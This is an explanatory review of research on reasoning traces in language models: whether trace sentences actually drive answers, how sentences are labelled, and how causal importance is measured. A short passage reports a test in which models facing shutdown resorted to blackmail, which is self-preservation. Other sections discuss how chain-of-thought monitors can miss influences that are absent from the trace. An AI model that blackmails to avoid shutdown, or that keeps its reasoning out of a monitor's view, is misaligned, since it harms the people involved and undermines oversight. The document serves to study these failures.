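# How Much of a Reasoning Trace Is Deliberation and How Much Is Narration

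## What a reasoning trace is, and what would make it deliberation or narration

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long text before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. It tends to read like scratch work, with a restatement of the question, a plan, calculations, doubts about a result and returns to earlier steps. Models solve many hard problems in mathematics, science and programming far more often with a trace than without one.

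Some sentences in the trace may not help the model reach its answer. Deliberation is trace text that the model uses in reaching its answer. Narration is trace text that reads like reasoning but does not affect the answer. The difference matters to a monitor, a person or model that reads traces to detect errors or misbehaviour. It also bears on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what led to the answer. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the leading laboratories rarely publish raw traces.

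### Why written text can serve as working memory

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To choose the next token, it passes the whole text so far through a fixed stack of layers, once. It then appends the token and starts again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

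where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else carries over from round to round. (Real systems store some intermediate results to save time, but the model would recompute the same ones from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the situation to that of a person alone with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word per interval. This person would have to write down partial results. They might also do several steps in their head before writing one word, or use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. The board would be indispensable to them and still a poor record of what they did.

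Some calculations have to go through the text. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify "sufficiently long" using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can complete between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, nearly all of it due to the layers rather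 than the length of the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure and find that it correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Eleven thousand operations is a high limit, though, and plenty of ordinary questions probably need fewer. The argument shows that on long enough problems the model must use some of the text to reach its answer. It does not identify which sentences those are or guarantee that a reader would understand them. On whether a reader would understand them, Korbak and colleagues rely on an empirical tendency. Models learn from human writing first, and so far they mostly use words in the trace much as people do.

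### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning leaves the wording of the trace largely free. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case, the model R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, each with a trace and an answer. A program checked only whether the answer was right and whether the trace was between the required tags. Training then made outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the score applies to the whole output, a sentence that contributed nothing to a correct answer gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. For the later model R1, though, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and a safety reward that took both the trace and the answer into account.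 Developers also sometimes grade traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this happened in some training of recent OpenAI models and in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes of three Anthropic models.

### One problem and three questions

How many binary digits does the hexadecimal number 66666 have? Hexadecimal is base 16, and four binary digits encode one hexadecimal digit, so the quick route gives 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 0110, and nobody counts a zero at the front of a number. The correct answer is 19. Here is a trace for this problem, invented as an illustration, with the category of each sentence in brackets:

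1. The question is how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. (restatement: repeats the question or an earlier step)
2. I will count the hexadecimal digits and multiply by four. (planning: what to do next)
3. There are five digits, so that gives 5 × 4 = 20. (substantive inference: derives something new)
4. Hmm, I am not sure. (self-talk: a remark on the reasoning, with no problem content)
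5. Let me test that on the first digit: 6 is 0110 in four bits. (checking: tests an earlier result)
6. Wait, that starts with a zero, and leading zeros do not count, so 20 is wrong. (backtracking: abandons or corrects an earlier line)
7. Dropping the one leading zero leaves 20 − 1 = 19. (substantive inference)
8. So 66666 has 19 binary digits. (restatement)

The bracketed labels describe only what a sentence appears to do, which a reader can judge from the text given an agreed set of categories. A second question is whether the answer depends on the sentence. Testing this takes an experiment in which someone alters or removes the sentence, or has the model generate that part again, and checks whether the answer changes. A third question is whether the sentence came before or after commitment, the point from which the model's eventual answer can be identified and no longer changes.

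People often confuse these two questions, but they can have different answers even in an eight-sentence trace. Sentence 4, "Hmm, I am not sure", reads as filler. But suppose that whenever the model writes something else at that point, it goes straight to a final answer of 20. Then the result depends on sentence 4, and the sentence comes before commitment. Sentence 7 is a real calculation and the first to contain the correct number. But if the model arrives at 19 from sentence 6 however it continues, it has already committed, and letting it rewrite sentence 7 doesn't change the answer. If an experimenter instead overwrites sentence 7 with "leaves 18", the model may well copy the error into its answer. So even the second question can have two answers for the same sentence, depending on the intervention.

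Measurements on real traces show the same kind of split. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps from one trace on a geometry problem. In both, the model suggests it may have made an error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of a point. The two steps look equally important to a reader. The researchers had the model continue the trace many times from before and after each step. The first step did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer, and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

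The 66666 problem comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model on problems it solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. In the trace the paper analyses, the model is at first on course to answer 20, which is wrong. At sentence 13 it turns to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of ending on the right answer jumps. Stopping the trace there and asking for an answer would not reveal this jump, because the model has not yet done the conversion. It then gets 419,430, derives 19 from that, notes the conflict with 20 and rechecks its arithmetic. It does not mention that leading zeros don't count until sentence 66. That observation produces the answer in the invented trace, but in the real one it explains an answer the model had already found by converting to decimal.

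### Computing an answer or rationalising it

Doubts about faithfulness are older than today's reasoning models. Turpin and colleagues put hints in the prompt and found that models often followed them without mentioning them in the trace (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased traces to see whether the answer changed, and found signs of unfaithfulness, especially in larger models (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023).

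Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, proposed an explanation for such failures. On an easy task, the model can compute the answer internally, and the trace may then be a rationalisation of it. On a task the model cannot do without a trace, it has to do the computation in the trace, and they argue that a monitor can then rely on it. In the running example, a model needed the eight sentences if it replies "20" when asked outright and "19" after writing them, but not if it replies "19" outright. If a model needed its trace, we can infer that it used it, but a model that could have managed without one may still have used it, as people do sums on paper that they could do in their heads.

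Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accept the distinction but show that it is too coarse. They count a trace as necessary for an answer if the model gives that answer less than 1% of the time without a trace, which rules out rationalisation. They then compare how often the model reaches that answer with and without a particular piece of information in the prompt. On a hard medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that needed a trace, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence.

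This is possible because a trace can be necessary for one part of a task while another factor takes effect outside it. A model might need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account within a single pass. Bürger and colleagues therefore grade necessity by levels:

- At level 0 the answer may not need the trace at all.
- At level 1 the answer needs it.
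- At level 2 the model cannot process the factor that the monitor is looking for separately from the trace.
- At level 3 the model must devote a run of consecutive passes mainly to that factor.

They found failures at the first three levels and conjecture that traces become dependable at level 3 if the run is long enough. A trace can therefore consist entirely of deliberation and still omit something that influenced the result.

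### The objection that the words need not mean what they say

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) raise a more radical doubt, about the sentences that do help. They accept that trace tokens improve accuracy, but urge researchers to stop treating them as thoughts and argue that readers should not take the words at face value. DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's traces as a sign of rethinking. When people say "aha", they are reporting a change that has already taken place in them. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no lasting inner state to report, and that its next pass differs from the previous one only by one more token in the input. They allow that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning, but think this may be an accident of imitating human text and that users should not rely on it.

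Several experiments support them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained models to write rows of dots in place of a trace, and the models solved two algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. Each dot gives the model's layers one more position for calculation, and later positions can use the result. The models learned this only with dense, specific supervision, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models also compute over filler. When such a model has to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appears in its internal activations early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer, though the filler text contains none of them.

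In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Some models trained on the steps of a standard search algorithm applied to the maze in question, some on steps from an unrelated maze, and some on solutions alone. On new mazes of the training type, the models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, those trained on swapped traces 83.3%, and those trained on solutions alone 10.0%. Yet the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that fitted the maze they were solving. Reinforcement learning did not reliably link valid traces to correct answers either. In one model that had learned from correct traces, it raised accuracy on one type of maze from 40.8% to 63.7% while the share of valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

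Much of the reply comes from the same research group. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, repeated the swap on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every step. They trained their models on problems of up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always guessing zero would score about 15%.

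| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |

Here swapped traces gave slightly worse results than no trace at all, and on long problems only traces with most of their content intact helped much. It is unclear why swapping helped so much in the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than its meaning, but that would not predict the collapse in arithmetic. The scrambled rows partly support the objection, since none of those traces passed the checker. However, the checker fails a whole trace for one garbled block, even if every later sentence is in order, and accuracy drops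 as the garbled part grows. The more troubling result is that the model that saw only correct traces gave an invalid derivation for 31.6% of its correct answers on problems of 23 operations.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave models already trained on ordinary text a trace with the numbers masked and asked them to finish the problem. Wordier versions of the same reasoning helped somewhat, and filler of the same length produced none of that gain. They also compared longer and shorter traces in which a model followed the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy on a standard mathematics test. This weighs somewhat against the idea that tokens help mainly by giving the model more time to compute. It does not contradict other filler results, which come from different tasks and partly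 from much larger models.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to read a trace as a transcript. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the trace's content affects the answer, particularly for models that learned from human text first, although Valmeekam and colleagues did find largely similar results when they fine-tuned one such model on their mazes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states, and describes what would be evidence against that view. Changing a relevant step in the text should systematically change the answer. Extra text of the same length without the content should not have the same effect. The model should commit to an answer internally after the text, not before it. In the invented trace, overwriting 0110 with 1110 in sentence 5 should change the answer back to 20, eight lines of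 dots should not produce 19, and nobody should be able to read 19 from the model's activations before it has written the first digit.

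## Sorting sentences by the job they appear to do

To measure what share of a trace is planning or self-talk, researchers divide the trace into steps and label each one. They must decide how long a step is, which labels to use and whether a step can have more than one. They usually use another language model to label the thousands of steps. Published schemes differ on all of these points, and the differences can make the measured share several times larger or smaller.

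### From four behaviours to eight sentence types

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller parts, and backward chaining means working from the desired result towards the given information. On the 66666 problem, a model would be chaining backwards if it worked out that a number with 20 binary digits needs a leading digit of 8 or more, so the answer can't be 20. These four labels are useful for comparing how often models show each behaviour, but they don't cover a whole trace, because an ordinary calculation or a repeated sentence falls under none of them.

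Bogdan and colleagues adapted an earlier framework to sort sentences into eight types: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (which includes backtracking), self-checking, result consolidation and final answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each sentence one or more of these labels, or "unknown" if it was purely stylistic. The 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems, averaged 144 sentences. Active computation made up 32.7% of sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. Problem setup made up 2.4% and final answers 0.7%, which leaves about 15% for result consolidation, self-checking and anything unlabelled.

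These shares come from one mid-sized model on problems it finds hard. They may also understate what the model does late in a trace. Bogdan and colleagues analyzed only the sentences before the model had settled on an answer, and if the shares also exclude the later text, they omit a good deal of final checking and repetition.

### Episodes from people solving problems aloud

Another family of schemes comes from research on people. Alan Schoenfeld, who studied mathematics education, worked from hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud while solving unfamiliar problems. In *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), he divided each session into episodes of reading, analysis, planning, implementation, exploration and verification. A seventh category, monitoring, was added later for remarks on how the work is going. According to his episode theory, success depends on how people manage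 their knowledge as well as on how much they have, so someone who knows every theorem a problem needs may still spend the whole session on a hopeless approach.

In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the seven episodes to label 3,087 sentences by hand. The sentences came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, a US college admission test. Some sentences did one thing while the passage around them did another, such as planning how to verify something. So they gave each paragraph one of three broad labels (general, explore or verify) and each sentence one of the seven episodes.

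*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger follow-up by the same group, presented ThinkARM, a pipeline in which GPT-5 labels sentences using a detailed guidebook. The group dropped the paragraph labels to simplify comparison and added an eighth episode, answer. GPT-5 then labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, including the text of its final answers. The last column gives the number of sentences that people labelled by hand, drawn from several models' responses to nine of the problems.

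| Episode | What the sentence does | DeepSeek-R1, % of tokens | Hand-labelled set, % of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implement | Calculates, substitutes values, sets up notation | 36.35 | 34.2 |
| Analyze | Explains or deduces without concrete calculation | 30.75 | 18.0 |
| Verify | Judges a result or a method | 10.16 | 14.7 |
| Explore | Suggests a possibility without committing to it | 9.21 | 8.4 |
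| Plan | Announces the next step | 5.67 | 9.9 |
| Read | Repeats the problem | 3.47 | 3.7 |
| Answer | States an answer to the problem, final or provisional | 2.86 | 5.3 |
| Monitor | Makes a brief remark without content, such as "Hmm" | 1.54 | 5.7 |

### Labelling the connections too

A list of sentence types doesn't show how the sentences connect. "That is wrong" means little unless we know what "that" refers to. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) therefore turn each trace into a graph. The nodes are steps, and every edge runs from an earlier step to a later one. A node is usually a sentence, but they split a sentence whose halves do different jobs, as in "so x is 17, but I should double-check".

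There are eight types of node for the model's own text. Planning, reasoning and reflection are the basic ones. Fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion cover special cases that would otherwise count as reasoning. The 14 types of edge fall into four groups:

- Some record where content came from. An "infer" edge joins a premise to what follows from it, and "restate", "elaborate-fact" and "exemplify" edges join a step to its repetition, detail or example. An "execute" edge joins a plan to the step that carries it out.
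- Some lead to a plan. "Proceed" marks what motivated it, "decompose" a split into smaller plans, "verify" the start of a check and "backtrack" a switch to an alternative.
- Some show the attitude of a remark to an earlier step, which may be "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".
- "Support" and "attack" join two statements that agree or conflict.

In this vocabulary, a proof by contradiction is an assumption that a later reasoning step attacks. Lee and colleagues used Gemini models to build graphs of 1,260 traces containing about 248,000 steps in total. The traces came from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. Reasoning was the most common node type. Assumptions made up 2.8% of nodes and examples 1.1%.

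Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, use a finer set of 17 categories in five groups (analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection). The reflection group separates checking the work so far from considering what would have happened otherwise, explaining why something failed, and changing strategy. They argue that broad groups can hide real differences. For example, the suggestion group was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful traces, but two of its categories, hypotheses and analogies, differed between the two. They treat each paragraph as one step, and 82.2% of paragraphs needed only one label. Splitting the same traces into sentences would have given about 1.6 times as many steps.

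All of these schemes reflect what their designers expected to find. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, tried to avoid this by having a language model propose the categories. Their method, LOT, works as follows:

1. The labelling model reads two traces, from different reasoning models on the same question, and describes how they differ.
2. It looks for these features in further traces. Each trace becomes a list of numbers recording which features it has, or how often.
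3. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell from the numbers which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a trace wrong, the labelling model proposes more features. The process ends after 20 rounds without a change, or at a fixed limit.

The researchers replaced the models' names with neutral codenames (one was "Omelet") so that the labelling model could not rely on what it had read about them. Across 12 open models, the resulting classifiers identified which of two models wrote a trace 80–100% of the time when the models differed substantially. They were on average 11.7% more accurate than classifiers built on Gandhi and colleagues' behaviours when comparing models of different sizes. The features include some that few researchers would have put on a list, such as writing out a molecule's structure to "visualise" it or using Python functions on a mathematics problem.

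However, the method selects features that distinguish one model from another. If arithmetic takes up a third of every model's trace, LOT is unlikely to propose it as a category. Its taxonomies are good evidence that fixed lists miss things, but they don't show how a typical trace divides up.

### How well labellers agree

A share means little if two careful people would have labelled the sentences differently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading here, because two people who labelled nearly everything "calculation" without reading it would agree most of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore report Krippendorff's alpha,

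α = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance),

where D(observed) is how often the annotators disagreed and D(chance) is how often they would have disagreed by handing out the same labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives about 0. Four of the authors labelled 31 traces, two people to a trace, and reached an alpha of 0.885 on the node types. If random labelling would have produced disagreement on 70% of steps, say, the annotators disagreed on about 8%. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

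Most of the disagreements were about whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one sentence noted that a point was a midpoint and then proposed the midpoint formula. One annotator labelled it as reasoning because of the first part, and another labelled it as planning because of the second. The annotators all used a segmentation that one of them had prepared, so the alpha does not measure disagreement about where one step ends and the next begins.

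Gemini models labeled the full set of traces, and they matched the human labels much more closely on nodes than on edges. The best model for nodes had an alpha of 0.820 against the human labels, not far below the level of agreement between people. The best model for edges reached 0.677, compared with 0.919 between people. The node counts are therefore more trustworthy than results that depend on following edges through the graph.

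ThinkARM has a larger human check. Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 sentences from reasoning traces by hand, and GPT-5 gave the same label to 86% of them. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure with the same form as alpha, was 0.825. Their full table of errors also seems to cover 732 sentences from models that don't write long traces. In that table, GPT-5 labelled 1,115 sentences "analyze", compared with 1,407 for the human labellers, and 2,976 "implement", compared with 2,666. It gave the "implement" label to 225 sentences that people had labelled "analyze". The undercount and the overcount almost cancel, so DeepSeek-R1's combined 67% for the two episodes is probably about right, but the split between them is less certain.

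Monitoring is the more worrying case because it comes closest to pure self-talk. People labelled 445 sentences in the set as monitoring, while GPT-5 labelled 392, GPT-4.1 labelled 521 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled only 248. A project's choice of labelling model could therefore halve or double the amount of self-talk it reported from the same text.

The other schemes have weaker support. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.811 between their labelling model and experts on the 17 categories, but averaging over categories instead of steps lowers it to 0.594, because agreement is poor on the rare ones. The rare categories include two of the deeper kinds of reflection, which are the main reason to want 17 categories. Bogdan and colleagues do not compare GPT-4o's labels with human ones. They trained a probe to predict a sentence's label from the model's internal activations, and it scored 0.71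 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels aren't arbitrary, but the activations also contain information about the wording, so a probe could score well by picking up the same surface cues that GPT-4o used.

Written instructions seem to matter a great deal when a model labels sentences. In the SAT study, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 matched human labels 60% of the time with a bare prompt and 68% with the guidebook. In ThinkARM, which used a revised guidebook and different problems, the same model matched human labels 86% of the time.

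### Fitting the schemes together

The next table sorts the labels of four schemes into the kinds of text that matter for telling deliberation from narration. The sorting is approximate, and "part of" means the label also covers other things.

| Kind of text | Four behaviours | Eight sentence types | ThinkARM | ReasoningFlow nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Subgoal setting | Plan generation | Plan, part of explore | Planning |
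| Substantive inference | Backward chaining | Active computation | Implement, analyze | Reasoning |
| Backtracking and checking | Backtracking, verification | Self-checking, part of uncertainty management | Verify, part of explore | Part of planning, reasoning and reflection |
| Self-talk | None | Part of uncertainty management | Monitor | Part of reflection |
| Restatement | None | Problem setup, part of fact retrieval and result consolidation | Read | Restatement |
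| No clear match | None | Most of fact retrieval, final answer emission | Answer | Fact, assumption, example, conclusion |

Recalled facts are the largest group that fits neither deliberation nor narration. "Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits" adds information that was not already in the text, so it isn't a restatement, but it derives nothing. In the eight-type scheme, a fifth of all sentences have this label. In ThinkARM, recalling a theorem falls under "analyze". Statements of an answer are also hard to classify, because the first "so the answer is 20" may be an inference while the fourth is a repetition, and both can get the same label.

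Restatement is spread across more labels than any other kind of sentence. ThinkARM's read label covers only repetition of the problem, so a sentence that repeats an earlier result goes under implement, answer or something else. Bogdan and colleagues define fact retrieval to include "problem details", so that label can also cover repetition of the question. Only ReasoningFlow has a single label for repeating either the question or an earlier step. We should therefore treat the 2.4% for problem setup and the 3.47% for read as minimum figures for restatement.

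Checking raises a different problem because it often spans a whole passage. The real 66666 trace is an example. Bogdan and colleagues publish its first 74 sentences, numbered from 0, with GPT-4o's labels. The labels in the other two columns below are based on ThinkARM's guidebook and ReasoningFlow's definitions. Neither team labelled this trace, and some of the choices are debatable.

| Sentence | Published label | ThinkARM rules | ReasoningFlow definitions |
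|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Hmm, let's see." | Uncertainty management | Monitor | Reflection |
| 5: gives the number from the question again | Fact retrieval | Read | Restatement |
| 13: suggests converting to decimal instead | Plan generation | Explore | Planning |
| 44: "There's a discrepancy here." | Uncertainty management | Verify | Reflection |
| 46: proposes to check the calculations | Self-checking | Verify | Planning |
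| 50–58: repeat nine earlier calculations | Active computation | Implement | Reasoning |
| 59: "That seems correct." | Result consolidation | Verify | Reflection |
| 66: suggests that leading zeros don't count | Plan generation | Explore | Reasoning |

Sentence 13, the switch to decimal that led to the correct answer, is a plan in two schemes but exploration in ThinkARM, because it begins with "Alternatively, maybe". It would therefore add to the amount of planning found in some studies but not in others. The published label for sentence 66 looks like a plain mistake, since the sentence explains something rather than planning anything.

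According to Lee and colleagues, the eight-type scheme labels every step inside a check as self-checking. Here, the reasoning model rechecks its conversion in sentences 46 to 62, but GPT-4o labeled only sentence 46 as self-checking. It labeled the other 16 mostly as computation and consolidation. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the model hardly checks its work, even though this one check takes up almost a quarter of the published text. The paragraph labels in the SAT study would have identified the whole check. ReasoningFlow can represent it with edges that link each repeated calculation to the original it supports.

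### How much self-talk the labels find

The "uncertainty management" category makes up 14.0% of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, and the "monitor" category makes up 1.54% of DeepSeek-R1's. The models and problems differ, but most of this ninefold gap probably comes from how the categories are defined and what unit is counted.

The first difference is in how the labels are defined. In the 66666 trace, 13 of the 74 sentences have the uncertainty label. Five of them contain something about the problem, such as a reminder that five digits of four bits should give 20. The other eight are remarks like "So, which is correct?" Under ThinkARM's guidebook, perhaps two of the 13 would count as monitoring, because a sentence that questions whether a result is right belongs under verify, and "Wait" followed by any real content is labeled according to that content.

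Then there is the unit. The two ways of counting are related by

share of tokens = share of sentences × (average length of these sentences ÷ average length of all sentences).

Self-talk sentences are very short, so self-talk makes up a smaller share of tokens than of sentences. The eight content-free remarks in the 66666 trace total 46 words, while sentence 67 alone, a muddled attempt to explain the leading zero, has 37. Monitoring makes up 5.7% of sentences in ThinkARM's hand-labelled set, and the SAT study, which also labelled sentences by hand, found about 6% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. If monitoring's 1.54% share of tokens comes from similar text, the average monitoring sentence is about a quarter as long as the average sentence overall. Planning also falls, from 9.9% of sentences to 5.67% of tokens, and analysis rises from 18.0% to 30.75%, although the sentence and token figures don't cover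 exactly the same models and problems.

Counting tokens is better for measuring how much of the model's writing is filler, but counting sentences is better for measuring how often the model stops to comment on its work. Even a two-word doubt can redirect everything after it, and a token count would give it almost no weight.

For the seven open reasoning models in ThinkARM, monitoring takes up between 0.87% and 2.09% of tokens. The same paper's breakdown by field of mathematics puts monitoring at 5% to 13%. That breakdown is also described as shares of tokens, but it is hard to reconcile with the totals unless it actually counts sentences. By either set of figures, pure self-talk looks like a small part of the text.

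A sentence of any type can be narration, so the other 95% or more isn't necessarily deliberation. For example, the nine calculations repeated in sentences 50 to 58 give exactly the same products and sums as the first time. The model may have worked them out again, which could have exposed an error, or it may have copied them from more than 25 sentences earlier. The words and labels would be the same either way. The labels also don't show whether the repetition made the model more likely to end on 19. Even the small share of self-talk isn't a minimum for narration, because some of those short remarks may change what the model does next.

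ReasoningFlow's edges do not get around this problem, because they record which earlier steps each step appears to build on. Lee and colleagues compared the edges with a measure from Bogdan and colleagues, who block the model's access to one step and record how much its predictions for a later step change. On traces from two models, the measure predicted the edges no better than guessing the nearest preceding steps. Lee and colleagues then examined 30 of the strongest dependencies that the measure found but the graph lacked, and only 23% were errors in the graph. The measure has its own weakness, because models are not trained with part of their text blocked, but a careful reader's account of how steps depend on each other is clearly not a reliable guide to what the model used.

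## Testing whether a step affects the answer

A step's causal importance is how much the final answer changes when researchers alter the step, remove it or have the model write it differently. Researchers need control over the text of the trace to measure this, which is another reason most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

A reasoning model chooses each token partly at random, so it can reach different answers from the same text. Most of the measures below therefore compare the distribution of answers with a step to the distribution without it. For example, the model might answer "19" in 80 of 100 runs and "20" in the rest when the step is present, and give them in different proportions when it is removed.

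### Forcing an answer

Lanham and colleagues already used forced answering in 2023. The experimenter cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues do this at every sentence. They append "Therefore, the final answer is" and collect 100 answers. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the difference between the answers they get just before it and the answers they get just after it. They measure this difference with the KL divergence,

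D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where the sum runs over all the answers a, P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a in one situation, and Q(a) is the share in the other. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that without a certain sentence the model answers 19 in 30% of runs and 20 in 70%, and that with the sentence the shares are 80% and 20%. Then D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

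A forced answer shows what the model can conclude from the text so far, so it reveals little about steps that prepare for later work. This test gives a sentence that starts the right approach, like the switch to decimal conversion in the 66666 trace, an importance near zero and attributes the whole effect to the calculation that follows.

### Letting the model write something else

Resampling means letting the model continue many times from the same point. Bogdan and colleagues use it to define counterfactual importance, which they calculate for a sentence S as follows:

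1. They keep the trace up to just before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with some replacement sentence T.
2. They keep the trace up to and including S, and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, they discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S. To judge this, they use a small language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and they count T as different if its similarity to S is below 0.8, the median in their data.
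4. They compute the KL divergence between the answers that remain in the first set and the answers in the second.

In symbols,

importance(S) = D[ p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

The replacements for sentence 13 of the 66666 trace, where the model turns to decimal, show why step 3 is needed. Of the five that Bogdan and colleagues list, two led to the right answer. In one of these, the model again proposes converting the number to decimal, and keeping such replacements in the "without" set would make the plan seem to matter less than it does. In the other, it proposes converting the number "step by step". The remaining three led to a wrong answer, although in one of them the model began by writing the first digit as 0110, including the leading zero.

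Bogdan and colleagues use the same continuations to measure how sentences affect each other. They calculate how much more often a later sentence, or a close paraphrase of it, appears when S is in the trace. One problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence adding up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

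Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average trace in this study has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence means generating about 14,400. Resampling is also unreliable where the context nearly determines the next sentence, as it often does in the middle of a calculation. Few replacement sentences then differ in meaning from the original, and if fewer than about ten do, the estimate is mostly noise.

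The model may also write the removed content a few sentences later, in which case the answer stays the same and the sentence looks unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling repeatedly. They remove a sentence, search the new continuation for its closest match, and if the match is close enough they resample from there. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only continuations where the content never comes back:

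importance++(S) = D[ p(answer | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

The test used a scenario in which a model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The traces came from four open-weight models, and all ended in blackmail. With ordinary counterfactual importance, all kinds of sentences scored about equally. With the stricter measure, sentences that form a plan stood out as more important, while statements about the model's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. The survival statements also disappeared after roughly one to four rounds.

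Plans score high partly because of how the measure works. A continuation that never contains anything like "threaten to expose the affair" almost by definition doesn't end in blackmail. This doesn't explain the low score for statements about survival, so I would put more weight on that result.

### Blocking attention to a step

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues leave the text unchanged but stop every later token from attending to one sentence in any layer. They again use KL divergence to compare the model's predictions for each later token with and without the block, then average the logarithm of the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence.

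This measures the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling measures the total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the 66666 trace, one strong link runs from the model's early doubt about 20 (sentence 12) to its remark that the new method gives 19 (sentence 43), and another runs from that remark to the question of why the two numbers differ (sentence 65). The decimal value in sentence 32 has strong links to the start and end of the later recheck.

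Attention suppression needs far less computation than resampling, but text with blocked sentences is unlike the model's training data, so Bogdan and colleagues checked the results against resampling. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy.

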